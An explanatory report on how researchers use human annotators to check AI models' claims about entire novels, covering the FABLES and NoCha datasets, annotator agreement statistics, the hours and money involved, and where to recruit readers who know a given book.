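# Checking what AI models say about whole books: the cost and expertise of human annotators

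## What it takes to check a claim against a whole book

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in a whole novel at once and summarise it or answer questions about it, but some of what they write is wrong. To find out how much, researchers ask people who know the book to mark each of a model's statements about it as true or false. They use these labels to rank models and test automatic checkers. The work is slow because a novel takes many hours to read. Researchers also have to choose among hiring people who have already read the book, literary scholars, students, or workers on an online platform. Most of the published evidence concerns fiction in English.

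In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had AI models summarise 26 books, including *Yellowface*, R. F. Kuang's 2023 novel. Its narrator, June, is a struggling writer who passes off an unpublished manuscript by her successful friend Athena Liu as her own after Athena dies. One claim taken from a summary was that Patricia Liu, Athena's mother, "discovers that June has sold Athena's manuscript and confronts her". A reader of the novel marked the claim false, explaining that "Patricia never confronts June."

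Part of the claim is right, since Patricia is Athena's mother and June did sell the manuscript. To arrive at those four words, the checker has to work out whether Patricia finds out and whether she then confronts June. That means going over every scene with both women in it, along with any call, letter or secondhand report, and judging that none of them amounts to a confrontation. The novel never states that Patricia failed to confront June, so the evidence is the absence of such a scene anywhere in about 114,000 tokens of text (a token is the unit of text length used for models, on average about three quarters of an English word).

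### Claims, labels and the two main datasets

A book-length text has roughly 100,000 tokens or more (about 75,000 words) and is usually a novel. Researchers apply this minimum loosely. The shortest book in FABLES, for example, has just under 50,000 tokens.

Nobody can judge a summary of such a text simply true or false, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 break each summary into atomic claims, short statements that a checker can understand without seeing the rest of the summary. Each claim uses names instead of pronouns and, where possible, gives the time, place and cause of the event. The researchers compared 100 of these claims with the summaries and found nothing added or distorted. In a sample of 20 summaries, the splitting left out 3.8% of the sentences, most of them generic remarks. Some claims still combine several assertions (the Patricia claim contains at least four), so Kim and colleagues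 allowed more than one error label per claim.

The checker judges faithfulness, which means whether the book itself supports the claim, regardless of what is true outside it. Readers in FABLES chose among four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partial support and can't verify. Checkers can easily bring in outside knowledge. One summary described Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* as the first novel in the Icebreaker series, when it is the second. The reader labeled the claim "No", quoted no evidence, and noted that the correction did not come from the book, according to the entry that Kim and colleagues reproduce on the dataset's public page. Strictly speaking, "can't verify" would have been the better label, because the reader relied on outside knowledge.

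A gold label is a human verdict that researchers treat as the correct answer when they score models. If the label is wrong, a model loses a point for a right answer, so the checker's mistakes affect the model's score.

Much of the research rests on two datasets. FABLES contains 3,158 claims from 130 summaries that five models wrote of 26 books in early 2024. Fourteen readers labelled the claims for about $5,200. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presented NoCha, short for "A Novel Challenge", a dataset of 1,001 pairs of claims that readers of 67 books supplied for about $3,330. Each is a minimal pair, meaning a true claim and a false one that differ only in the false detail. A model earns credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly.

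One pair of claims on the *NoCha* website, one true and one false, is about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skill, while in the false claim her skill lets her work it out. One model rejected the true claim because the key had not come from a particular wooden chest, but accepted the same detail when it checked the false claim. Scoring only the false claim could have given the model a point for an answer that had little to do with the book.

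The two collections measure different things. The false claims in FABLES are mistakes that models made while summarising. In NoCha, people made up most of the false claims after the researchers asked them for ones that would be tricky for a model, although about 30% of the pairs include one claim that a model wrote.

Both teams relied mainly on books from 2023 and 2024 to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test text or writing about it. A model asked about *Little Women* can draw on the novel itself and more than a century of summaries and criticism, so it may answer correctly without using the copy it was given. Changing the characters' names does not solve the problem. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from novels in which other researchers had swapped the names, it recognised the originals and identified the swaps. Testing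 a model without the text does not rule out contamination either, because a model that fails may still remember enough to help it once it has the text. New books avoid the problem only for a while. The training data of a model trained in 2026 very probably includes reviews and plot summaries of a bestseller from 2023.

### Why searching the text falls short

Kim and colleagues told their readers to have read the entire book closely before they started checking claims, even though they also gave them a search box beside the text, which could be used to look up the names in a claim.

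Names are the most obvious obstacle. A search for "June" in *Yellowface* misses most of what June does, because she narrates the book as "I". It also misses the places where she goes by her pen name, Juniper Song. In Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals*, the heroine exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who turns out to be Roman Kitt, her rival at the newspaper. Anyone checking a claim about Roman's letters has to know that Carver's letters count. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this problem throughout their data, where the claims identified people by name but the passages that readers quoted as evidence often had only "he" or "she".

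Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either, because characters lie. In Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, Grace turns to a man called Tyson to get rid of a body. In a false claim from NoCha, she calls his brother Levi instead. GPT-4o correctly labelled the claim false, but its evidence included a lie that Tyson tells and a line that appears nowhere in the book. A search engine returns both the lie and the truth, and a reader needs to have followed the plot to tell them apart.

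Other claims depend on things that the author only implies. In *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a mystery by Benjamin Stevenson, the publisher Wyatt apologises to the narrator, Ernest, who has no idea why. Soon afterwards, an attentive reader can infer that Wyatt is sorry about a bad review that he thinks McTavish, one of his authors, wrote. Much later, the reader learns that someone else was behind the review. The claim that Wyatt apologises because he *believes* McTavish wrote it is therefore true. GPT-4o labelled the claim false and cited the later revelation, even though the claim is about what Wyatt believed when he apologised.

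The evidence needed to check a claim can also be far from the passage that seems to answer the question. The 1966 chapters of Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder* leave open which of two men is the father of Emily Sparrow's child, but a conversation in the present-day part of the novel settles it. Gemini Pro 1.5 relied on the uncertainty in the 1966 chapters and labelled a true claim about the father false.

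Claims that something never happens, like the one about Patricia and June, are harder to check. One scene is enough to prove that X confronts Y, but to prove that X never does, the checker has to rule out every scene in the book, including those that don't use the word "confront". An empty list of search results proves very little because searches can miss so much.

### How much of the book a claim needs

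To measure this, Karpinska and colleagues recorded the evidence scope of their claims, meaning how much of the book a checker needs to settle each one. Four annotators each labeled claims about two books they knew, covering 121 pairs from 8 books. For each claim, they chose one of three answers: one or two consecutive sentences, a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, or information from several separate parts of the text. The researchers then gave each pair the wider scope of its two claims.

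In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the line "Hi Sonya! Welcome to the manor. I'm Trey, Ace's son" is enough to confirm the claim that Trey, Ace's son, welcomes Sonya to the manor. Only 12.4% of the pairs could be checked this easily, with a sentence or two, while 39.7% needed a passage and 47.9% needed evidence from across the book.

When claims are counted individually, 47.1% of the false ones had the widest scope, compared with 38.0% of the true ones. This is consistent with refuting a claim taking more of the book than confirming one, but the gap is about 11 claims out of 121. Only one reader judged each book, and the widest category includes claims that depend on two distant chapters as well as claims that depend on the whole book. The claim writers also tried to make the claims hard, so an ordinary summary probably contains a larger share of easy ones.

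Karpinska and colleagues tested keyword search on the same 121 pairs. They used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They then gave GPT-4o the top-ranked excerpts, about 285 words each, and asked it to judge the claim from those alone. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

| Evidence needed | Number of pairs | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
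|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A passage | 48 | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Several parts of the book | 58 | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

Fifty excerpts made up 17% of a book on average, and even with that much text, accuracy was much lower on the widest claims than on the narrowest. Some of the weakness comes from the model itself. Given the complete book, GPT-4o got 47.7% of the widest pairs right, counting only books short enough for it to process. These results are for a 2024 model on small groups of pairs (one pair in the top row changes the score by almost seven points), so the percentages don't show what current systems can do. The gap between the rows is more useful because it follows from where the evidence lies in the book.

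FABLES allows a similar analysis of errors that models made without anyone trying to cause them. Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject and by the reasoning a reader needed to reject them. They called the reasoning direct if it took one step from the text, and indirect if it took several steps or if the reader argued that nothing in the book supported the claim. Indirect reasoning accounted for 50.2% and direct reasoning for 36.8%. A further 7.2% depended on a subjective judgement, and 5.7% needed information from outside the story, such as the order of the Icebreaker novels.

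| Subject of the error | Share | Indirect reasoning needed | What the model claimed | Why the reader rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | 48.8% | Roman Kitt's father presses him to join the family firm | The father pays bribes to get him the job he wants |
| Event | 31.5% | 46.5% | Patricia confronts June | It never happens |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | 61.1% | A man falls under suspicion because the murders are so meticulous | He is a suspect because he abused his former girlfriend |
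| The narrative as a whole | 11.2% | 55.6% | The story is non-linear, with flashbacks | It runs mostly in order |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | 50.0% | June admires Athena when they meet | Nothing in the book shows admiration |

Fewer than a third of the errors are invented events. The largest group is wrong statements about characters' relationships, traits or circumstances. Readers learn these things gradually over many chapters and can seldom point to one line that states them. Later datasets categorise errors differently. *LongNovel* (2026), whose 16 annotators specialise in Chinese language and literature, has separate categories for errors of time, number, relation and cause, and for fabricated events. *PRELUDE* (2025) replaces the summary with an invented backstory for a character, and its annotators consult the original novel to decide whether the backstory contradicts it.

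Kim and colleagues also asked their readers for evidence, which the readers found harder to give than a verdict. One could tell at once whether a novel "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a line that proved it, because the theme was implicit. Another could have used 20 or 30 quotations for a single broad claim. A third wrote that "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for claims about style and the author's intent.

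The readers cited nothing for 107 claims. Kim and colleagues judged that the quotations they did supply often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book to assess the claim. To audit the labels, a supervisor therefore needs someone else who knows the book to label the same claims.

### Measuring whether two checkers agree

With two sets of labels in hand, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of claims on which both readers chose the same label. It can flatter the readers. Suppose that Anna and Ben each label the same 100 claims from a fairly accurate summary:

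| | Ben: faithful | Ben: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: faithful** | 85 | 5 |
| **Anna: unfaithful** | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90 out of 100 claims. But each labeled 90 claims faithful, and two people who labeled claims at random at that rate, without opening the book, would agree on 82% of them by chance. Both would say "faithful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "unfaithful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

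Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If half the claims had been false, and the readers had agreed that 45 were true and 45 were false and disagreed on the same 10, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The readers would have agreed on 90% of claims in both cases.

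Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. The observed disagreement is divided by the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and drawn at random in pairs, and the result is subtracted from 1. Anna and Ben produced 200 labels between them, 180 "faithful" and 20 "unfaithful". Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, which makes it suitable for research on novels, where hardly anyone has read all the books.

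The mix of true and false claims matters when comparing datasets because it affects how often readers agree by chance. About 77% of the labels in FABLES are "faithful", and two readers could agree on 91.3% of claims and still have a kappa of 0.621, which implies chance agreement of about 77%. Half of NoCha's claims are true and half are false by design, which makes chance agreement less likely, and its alpha was 0.960.

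Neither statistic can detect an error that two readers share, such as the same false memory of an ending. An overall figure can also hide low agreement on the rarer label. Anna marked 10 claims as unfaithful, and Ben agreed with her on only 5 of them.

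## Estimating the hours and the money

Measuring agreement takes a second reader for every book, which doubles what a project pays its annotators. One formula covers their pay and the other costs:

cost = books × readers per book × (paid reading hours + claims per book × minutes per claim ÷ 60) × hourly wage + staff time + book purchases + model fees

Everything up to and including the hourly wage makes up the annotators' pay. Paid reading hours are the time each annotator spends reading the book before seeing any claims. They are zero when a project hires people who have already read the book, and otherwise they don't depend on how many claims the annotator checks. Staff time is the researchers' work, such as finding annotators, answering their questions and reviewing their labels. Model fees are what AI companies charge for processing text, usually by the token.

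### What FABLES paid for each claim

For each book, Kim and colleagues paid a reader $200 to check the claims in five summaries, give reasons and quotations, and comment on each summary as a whole. The work took about 11 hours on average, so readers earned about $18 an hour and each summary cost $40. Annotating all 26 books cost $5,200.

The 3,158 claims come to about 121 per book. Dividing the money by the claims gives about $1.65 each, and dividing the 286 hours of work (26 × 11) gives about 5.4 minutes each. In the formula:

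26 books × 1 reader × (0 + 121.5 × 5.43 ÷ 60) hours × $18.18 = $5,200

Those 5.4 minutes include looking up quotations and writing comments, so a project that only needs verdicts would probably take less time. NoCha provides a rough check on the figure, because Karpinska and colleagues paid second readers $1.66 to $2.77 to label each claim. If these readers earned the same $18 to $30 an hour as the people who wrote the claims, they spent about five and a half minutes on each one.

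Times varied widely around the average of 11 hours, with a standard deviation of 6.34 hours. A reader one standard deviation slower than average worked for about 17 hours and earned less than $12 an hour, while one who was faster by the same amount finished in under five hours and earned about $43 an hour. Under a flat fee, annotators earn less per hour when a job is slow, so it's worth timing a few people before setting the fee. The alternative is to pay by the hour. *LongNovel* based pay on all the hours that annotators worked, including the trial round.

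Model fees and books added little to the FABLES bill. Generating the 130 summaries cost $288, and splitting them into claims cost $8. The researchers also bought the 26 e-books, which would come to about $310 at an assumed $12 each. These bring the total to about $5,800, excluding the roughly $1,800 spent on having two models check claims against whole books and the researchers' own time, some of which went into the interface that the readers used.

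Hiring a second reader cost $200 to $250 per book for about 10 hours of work, and Kim and colleagues did it for only two books. Doing it for all 26 would have cost $5,200 to $6,500. They judged this unfeasible, partly because of the cost and partly because it is hard to find several people who have read the same recent novel.

### What paying for the reading would add

Kim and colleagues paid nothing for reading, because everyone they hired had already finished the book for pleasure. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read. At the FABLES wage, paying one reader per book for that time would have added $3,800 to $4,700 across the 26 books. This would have brought the annotators' pay to between $9,000 and $9,900, nearly double the actual amount.

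Measured reading speeds suggest a somewhat lower figure. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, reviewed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute, with most people between 200 and 320. The average book in FABLES has about 91,000 words, which would take 5.8 hours to read at the average speed, 7.6 at the slow end and 4.7 at the fast end. Paying for 5.8 hours a book would have added about $2,800.

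Most of the studies in the review used short texts, which are a poor guide to how fast someone reads a novel. Brysbaert therefore asked 48 regular readers to time themselves on the next book they read. The books averaged 107,000 words, and the readers averaged 260 words a minute, though one reader took more than 17 hours to finish. The group was unusually educated (14 had doctorates), and only 17 of the books were in English. An e-reader company reported a similar speed for the *Hunger Games* novel *Mockingjay*, whose 101,000 words took its average customer seven hours, or about 241 words a minute.

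People seem to read more slowly when nobody is watching them. Brysbaert describes an experiment by Daniel and Woody in which students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory, while students who read it at home reported taking 69 minutes. Both groups did equally well on a quiz. Reading a textbook is different from reading a thriller, but annotators also work at home, and they have to read more carefully than people reading for pleasure. People reading in a second language are slower too. For the average book in FABLES, 8 to 10 hours means a pace of about 150 to 190 words a minute, which seems sensible for close reading. A budget based on six hours would underpay many annotators.

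Any fixed allowance per book also ignores length. At 260 words a minute, Tessa Bailey's *Same Time Next Year* takes about two and a half hours to read and Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing* takes almost twelve, and both are in FABLES. A project that pays for reading can avoid this by basing the fee on word count.

### NoCha and the researchers' own time

The people who wrote claims for NoCha received $3 to $5 per pair and produced 6 to 10 pairs an hour. At that pace, the 1,001 pairs took 100 to 167 hours, and Karpinska and colleagues paid about $2,800 for them. They paid another $285 to the second readers, who labelled 152 claims, and $242 to the annotators who judged the evidence scope of 121 pairs, at $2 a pair. These payments make up the $3,330 they report as the cost of the dataset.

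Two of the researchers also spent about 160 hours each on the collection. They trained the writers, gave feedback, asked for clarification and checked every claim at least three times. Their 320 hours come to about 19 minutes per pair, while the writers needed 6 to 10 minutes to produce one. Even at the annotators' wage of $18 to $30 an hour, this time would have cost $5,760 to $9,600, roughly two to three times the total paid to annotators.

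Researchers usually cost more than that. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 people, from master's students to professors, recorded how 41 papers described their human annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues valued that time at about €6,300, using a German research funder's standard rates. The hours they list appear to add up to 160, or about €39 an hour. At that rate, the 320 hours spent on NoCha would cost about €12,600.

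Running the models on the claims cost about another $8,000, because each model received the entire book again for every claim. Claude 3 Opus alone cost an estimated $3,350, slightly more than the payments to all the annotators combined. Trying out three versions of the prompt with two models cost a further $3,000. These are 2024 prices. A project that only needs a set of labelled claims can leave out most of this spending, because it went on testing the models.

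The table also includes the reading the annotators did before the project hired them, based on one reader per book and 8 to 10 hours of reading. The assumed rate for both the reading and the researchers' time is $18 to $30 an hour.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,001 pairs | 100–167 | $2,800 |
| Labelling 152 claims a second time | | $285 |
| Judging the evidence scope of 121 pairs | | $242 |
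| Two researchers' time | 320 | $5,760–$9,600 |
| Running the models | | about $8,000 |
| Trying out prompts | | about $3,000 |
| Reading 67 books | 536–670 | $9,650–$20,100 |

The total is roughly $30,000 to $44,000, or $19,000 to $33,000 without the cost of running the models. Even without testing any models, a team that had to pay for everything else would need at least five times the published $3,330. Reading is the largest item at the upper estimate. With one reader per book, it takes three to seven times as long as writing the pairs, because NoCha has only about 15 pairs per book and a writer can finish them in an afternoon. FABLES has 121 claims per book, and checking them takes slightly longer than reading the book.

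### Pay rates in 2025 and 2026

The $18 an hour in FABLES dates from early 2024. Research projects from 2025 and 2026 give hourly rates from $7 to more than $30, depending on who does the work and where.

*MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems search for text and images in specialist subjects, is at the low end. It paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality, to work on questions from their own academic field. The paper describes this as competitive with teaching assistants' pay at the annotators' universities. Each question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 minutes to validate, which cost about $1.17 and $0.47 at the base rate.

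Students earned more for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate narratives. Four of them received €912.60 each for an estimated 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour. The university's standard rates for student assistants were €13.52 and, for those with a degree, €15.21. The researchers based their estimate on 4 minutes per document for one task and 10 minutes for the other. If the work had taken 60 hours, the students would have earned exactly €15.21 an hour.

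The closest match to the work in FABLES is *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a benchmark based on 16 published novels. Its expert evaluators earned more than $30 an hour, plus bonuses for quality. Its crowd workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

Applying these rates to the 26 books in FABLES gives the following costs for one reader per book:

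| Hourly rate | Checking claims only (286 hours) | Checking and reading (494–546 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $7, students in their own field | $2,000 | $3,500–$3,800 |
| $18.18, the FABLES readers in 2024 | $5,200 | $9,000–$9,900 |
| €18.30, students on short contracts | €5,200 | €9,000–€10,000 |
| $30, experts | $8,600 | $14,800–$16,400 |

At $30 an hour, a claim costs about $2.70 to check, or $4.70 to $5.20 if the expert is also paid to read the book. These are minimum figures, since the experts earned more than $30 an hour and received bonuses. The calculation is also based on experts needing the same 5.4 minutes per claim as ordinary readers, though they might be faster or more thorough.

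The $7 row is the least realistic for recent novels. A project can offer that wage where many students are qualified for the work, but few people have read any given book from the past year, and those who have can ask for more. Karpinska and colleagues paid annotators the rates they requested. All of these figures come from research projects, so they are also a poor guide to what an AI company would pay.

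### What published totals leave out

Some of the people a project pays turn out to be unsuitable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard many of the answers after paying for them. Only about 44% of the money went to answers they kept, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100 examples, so they were cheaper than the crowd workers once the discarded answers were counted.

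If FABLES had lost the same share of its work, the readers' pay would have risen from $5,200 to about $11,800. A loss that large is unlikely with a small group of freelancers whom the researchers know by name. But each failure would be harder to repair, because a replacement reader would have to know the same novel already or read it from the beginning.

Totals can also include work that nobody paid for. For *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), 32 students spent 455 hours checking labels that models had proposed, at a cost of about $2,500. That works out at $5.50 an hour, but some of the students were volunteers, so the figure says nothing about what the paid ones earned. A team that copied the method without volunteers would need a larger budget. (The model fees, at about $3,200, again exceeded the payments to people.)

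NoCha has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its $2,800 for 1,001 pairs comes to $2.80 per pair, less than the lowest rate the researchers paid, probably because five volunteers also wrote pairs. Three of them were researchers on the project, who each read three books and wrote claims about them to find out how hard the task was. At 8 to 10 hours a book, their reading alone took 72 to 90 hours. Another volunteer read a novel just to check someone else's labels.

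Projects also differ in whether they include the cost of their tools. The annotation for *StoryAlign* (2026), in which students of English rated stories, cost about $10,000, including developing and maintaining the annotation platform. The $5,200 for FABLES covers only the readers' fees, so comparing the two totals may make the students look far more expensive than they were.

Many earlier papers leave out details needed to plan a budget. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the source of the annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. They often left out pay as well, especially when the annotators were judging a model's output, as the annotators in FABLES did.

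## Finding people who know the book

To avoid paying annotators to read a book, a project has to hire people who have already read it. Most annotation projects choose their texts first and then look for people to label them, which works badly for recent novels because few people on any hiring site will have read a particular book from the past year. Some researchers have therefore let readers decide which books go into the dataset. Others have paid annotators to read the books, recruited literature students who had read many novels for their courses, or collected reviews that readers had already posted online.

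### Starting from what people have read

Kim and colleagues recruited readers for FABLES before choosing the books, reversing the usual order. On Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers, they looked for people who said they had read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. They chose 14 native English speakers, bought 26 of the books these people listed, and then had the models summarize them. Each annotator covered just under two books on average.

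With this method, researchers don't have to pay annotators to read the books or find a reader for a particular title, but they give up some control over the selection. Two of the 26 books in FABLES came out before 2023 (Elsie Silver's *Flawless* in 2022 and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* in 2020), and a third, David Grann's *The Wager*, is a work of history. The annotators' tastes also decide the mix of genres, which in this case leans towards romance.

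Annotators who have already read a book also work partly from memory. Kim and colleagues told their annotators that they should not need to reread the book to judge most of the claims. The models wrote the summaries in February 2024, so someone who read Laura Wood's *Agency for Scandal* when it came out in January 2023 would have been checking claims about it more than a year later.

Karpinska and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale for NoCha, with 18 Upwork freelancers and five volunteers covering 67 books, or about three each. They chose the books themselves, as ordinary readers do, but they were not otherwise typical readers. All had university degrees, one was an author who had taught college English, and another had a doctorate in English literature.

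Some of them also received advance copies, which publishers send to keen readers before a book goes on sale. This let them write claims about novels that were unpublished when the researchers collected the data. A model is very unlikely to have trained on such a book, but hardly anyone else has read it.

NoCha's annotators had to write claims as well as judge them, so they needed training. Karpinska and colleagues gave newcomers false claims written by a model and asked them to write the true counterparts. The standard offer was $45 for 15 pairs of claims or $100 for 30, though annotators could negotiate. When the researchers began adding books to the dataset, they worked only with the people who had written the best claims in the first round. They had added about ten books when they reported this. Keeping the best writers should reduce the time spent on training and corrections, but it leaves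 the choice of books to fewer people.

FABLES and NoCha share several researchers, and 20 of the 26 books in FABLES also appear in NoCha. The other six include the two older novels and the work of history. Reusing books saves money and probably some recruiting, but it makes the datasets less independent than they look, because a novel that is unusually easy or hard for models affects the results of both.

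A project that relies on people who have already read the books also needs them to stay available. NoCha has fewer than ten pairs for some books because the annotator had no time to write more, and only another reader of the same novel could have taken over.

### Paying people to read

Paying people to read lets researchers choose the books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. They tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. Two people read each book, and OpenAI reimbursed them for their copies. Each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other person's from 1 to 7.

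Readers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, longer than the 8 to 10 hours that Karpinska and colleagues assume, and more than an hour to write the summary. For 80 readers, that comes to at least 1,040 hours before any rating. At the hourly wage in FABLES, this time would cost about $18,900, more than three times the total paid to its annotators.

OpenAI hired the annotators as contractors, paid them by the hour and trained them fairly extensively. Many had worked on an earlier summarisation project. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers.

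Wu and colleagues got more judgments from each reading by having people judge many summaries of the same book. They tested two sizes of model, each trained in three ways, and generated at least three summaries of each book with each version, for a total of at least 18 per book. Twelve hours of reading, divided among 18 summaries, adds 40 minutes to the time needed to judge each one. It would add almost two and a half hours with five summaries per book, as in FABLES.

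However, the readers gave scores, and a low score shows that a summary is unreliable but not which statements are wrong. One model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* received 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy. It described a character called Vance searching for "his brother Oz", but Oz is the brother of the narrator, Finn, and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. A project that needs labels for individual claims could still use paid readers, since they would have to read the book either way.

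Wu and colleagues had people read whole books only for this final test. Training the model took far more human judgements, and OpenAI said it split up the task partly because reading whole books would take annotators many hours. The model summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Annotators compared each summary only with the text the model was given at that step. Reading and summarising a whole book took them more than 50 times as long as judging or writing one of these smaller summaries, so in the time needed for 100,000 of the smaller tasks, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

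Working from a passage alone saves a great deal of time, but annotators who do this don't know the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for their hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. A model given only the passage called it a marriage proposal, and an annotator with the same passage would have had little reason to object.

### Literature students

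Literature students have already read many novels closely for their degrees. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025) recruited mainly students of English at universities near their own in eastern China to write questions about English novels for *NovelQA*. They thank 16 annotators by name, 11 of them from Hangzhou Normal University. The dataset has 2,305 questions about 89 novels, 65 of which are out of copyright.

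The students chose novels they knew well and usually wrote 20 to 30 questions about each. Before starting, they looked at GPT-4's answers to sample questions. For each question they wrote, they had to supply the correct answer and evidence for it from the book. Because editions of an old novel can differ slightly, the researchers either gave a novel to one student or made sure that everyone working on it used the same text.

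The students earned $1.11 to $1.39 per question. At five or six questions an hour, they made $5.56 to $8.34 an hour, compared with a local minimum wage of $2.78. Three of the researchers then checked every question for errors, unclear wording and matters of opinion, and removed questions that were too easy for models. They kept 79.4%, so the students had written about 2,900. The work cost around $3,500 in total, or $1.52 per question kept.

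Wang and colleagues also had students answer multiple-choice questions about novels that they had read but not annotated. Finding these second readers was easy because most of the students attended the same university and had taken similar courses. Each novel took them two to three hours at most, and their answers matched the official ones with a kappa of 0.946.

NovelQA was cheap partly because the students had already done most of the reading for their degrees or as a hobby. But the novels students know best are often ones that models can answer questions about without the text. GPT-4 answered 60.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the books and only 71.8% with them, when guessing would have given 25%.

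GPT-4 may have got part of the 60.9% by ruling out unlikely options, but it also got 34.3% right when it had to write the answers itself, still without the books. Having the text would probably have helped GPT-4 more if it could have processed all of it, but many of the novels were too long, so the researchers cut off the endings. Contamination makes the models' scores hard to interpret, though it doesn't make the students' answers wrong.

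### Reviews that readers have already posted

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, used readers' ratings and reviews instead of hiring annotators. Their dataset, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, about nine times as many books as NoCha. They collected each novel's average rating on Goodreads and about 340,000 reviews in total, an average of more than 500 per book. They used AI models to rewrite the reviews as short comments sorted by topic, such as plot, characters, writing style and emotional impact.

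Goodreads users are not a random sample of readers, and they use the stars differently. People with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review, so a book that most readers gave three stars can have far too many five-star reviews. Before training their own model to rate novels, Yang and Jin removed reviews until the rest matched the spread of ratings for each book. They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers:

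adjusted rating = (rating − reviewer's average) / reviewer's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's average

A strict reviewer's ratings might average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, on a site where all ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If this reviewer gives a book four stars, the adjusted rating is (4 − 3) / 1 × 0.8 + 4 = 4.8.

The result is a better estimate of how much people liked the book, which is what Yang and Jin wanted to predict, but it doesn't help to decide whether Patricia Liu confronts June in *Yellowface*. Reviewers write about whatever interests them, and many avoid giving away the plot, so a confrontation may have happened even if hundreds of reviews don't mention it. Reviewers who do describe an event rarely say where in the book it occurs, and nobody has asked them to check. In LongStoryEval, the AI model may also have changed a review's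 meaning while rewriting it. To guard against this, Yang and Jin discarded versions that shared less than 40% of their words with the original, but a version that dropped a "not" could still pass that test.

The number of ratings on Goodreads gives a rough idea of how many people have read a novel. Researchers can check it before they try to recruit readers.

### Where to recruit

Researchers can look for annotators on several kinds of marketplace, which differ in what they allow a client to filter on.

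| Type of marketplace | Examples | What a researcher can filter on | How to find people who have read a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microtask site | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Country, number of past tasks, share of them approved, results of a test that the researcher sets | Post a short paid survey |
| Survey panel | Prolific | Members' answers about themselves, such as age, first language, education and occupation | Run a short paid survey and invite suitable people back |
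| Freelance site | Upwork | Skills, location, hourly rate, language level, feedback from past clients | Ask in the job advertisement and talk to the applicants |
| Firm that supplies experts | Surge AI, Mercor | Degrees, profession and experience, according to the client's request | Have the firm ask its annotators |

Researchers have to ask annotators whether they have read a particular recent novel, because none of the usual filters covers this. Filtering for a degree in English literature finds people who can probably read closely, but they may not have read *Fourth Wing*.

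Microtask sites suit work that takes a few minutes and needs no background knowledge. Wang and colleagues explain that Mechanical Turk workers wrote the questions for NarrativeQA, a 2018 dataset about books and film scripts, from summaries, so they didn't need to read the books. When Wu and colleagues later used the dataset, they found that a substantial percentage of the questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied. Someone who had read the book would have noticed the mismatch at once.

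A survey panel is a better place to look for prior readers, because a researcher can question many people cheaply. If a one-minute survey pays 20 cents and one member in 300 has read the novel, finding one reader costs $60, plus the site's fee. Paying someone to read the book for 12 hours at the wage in FABLES costs about $218. The survey is cheaper as long as at least one member in about 1,100 has read the book, and the same survey can cover 20 books.

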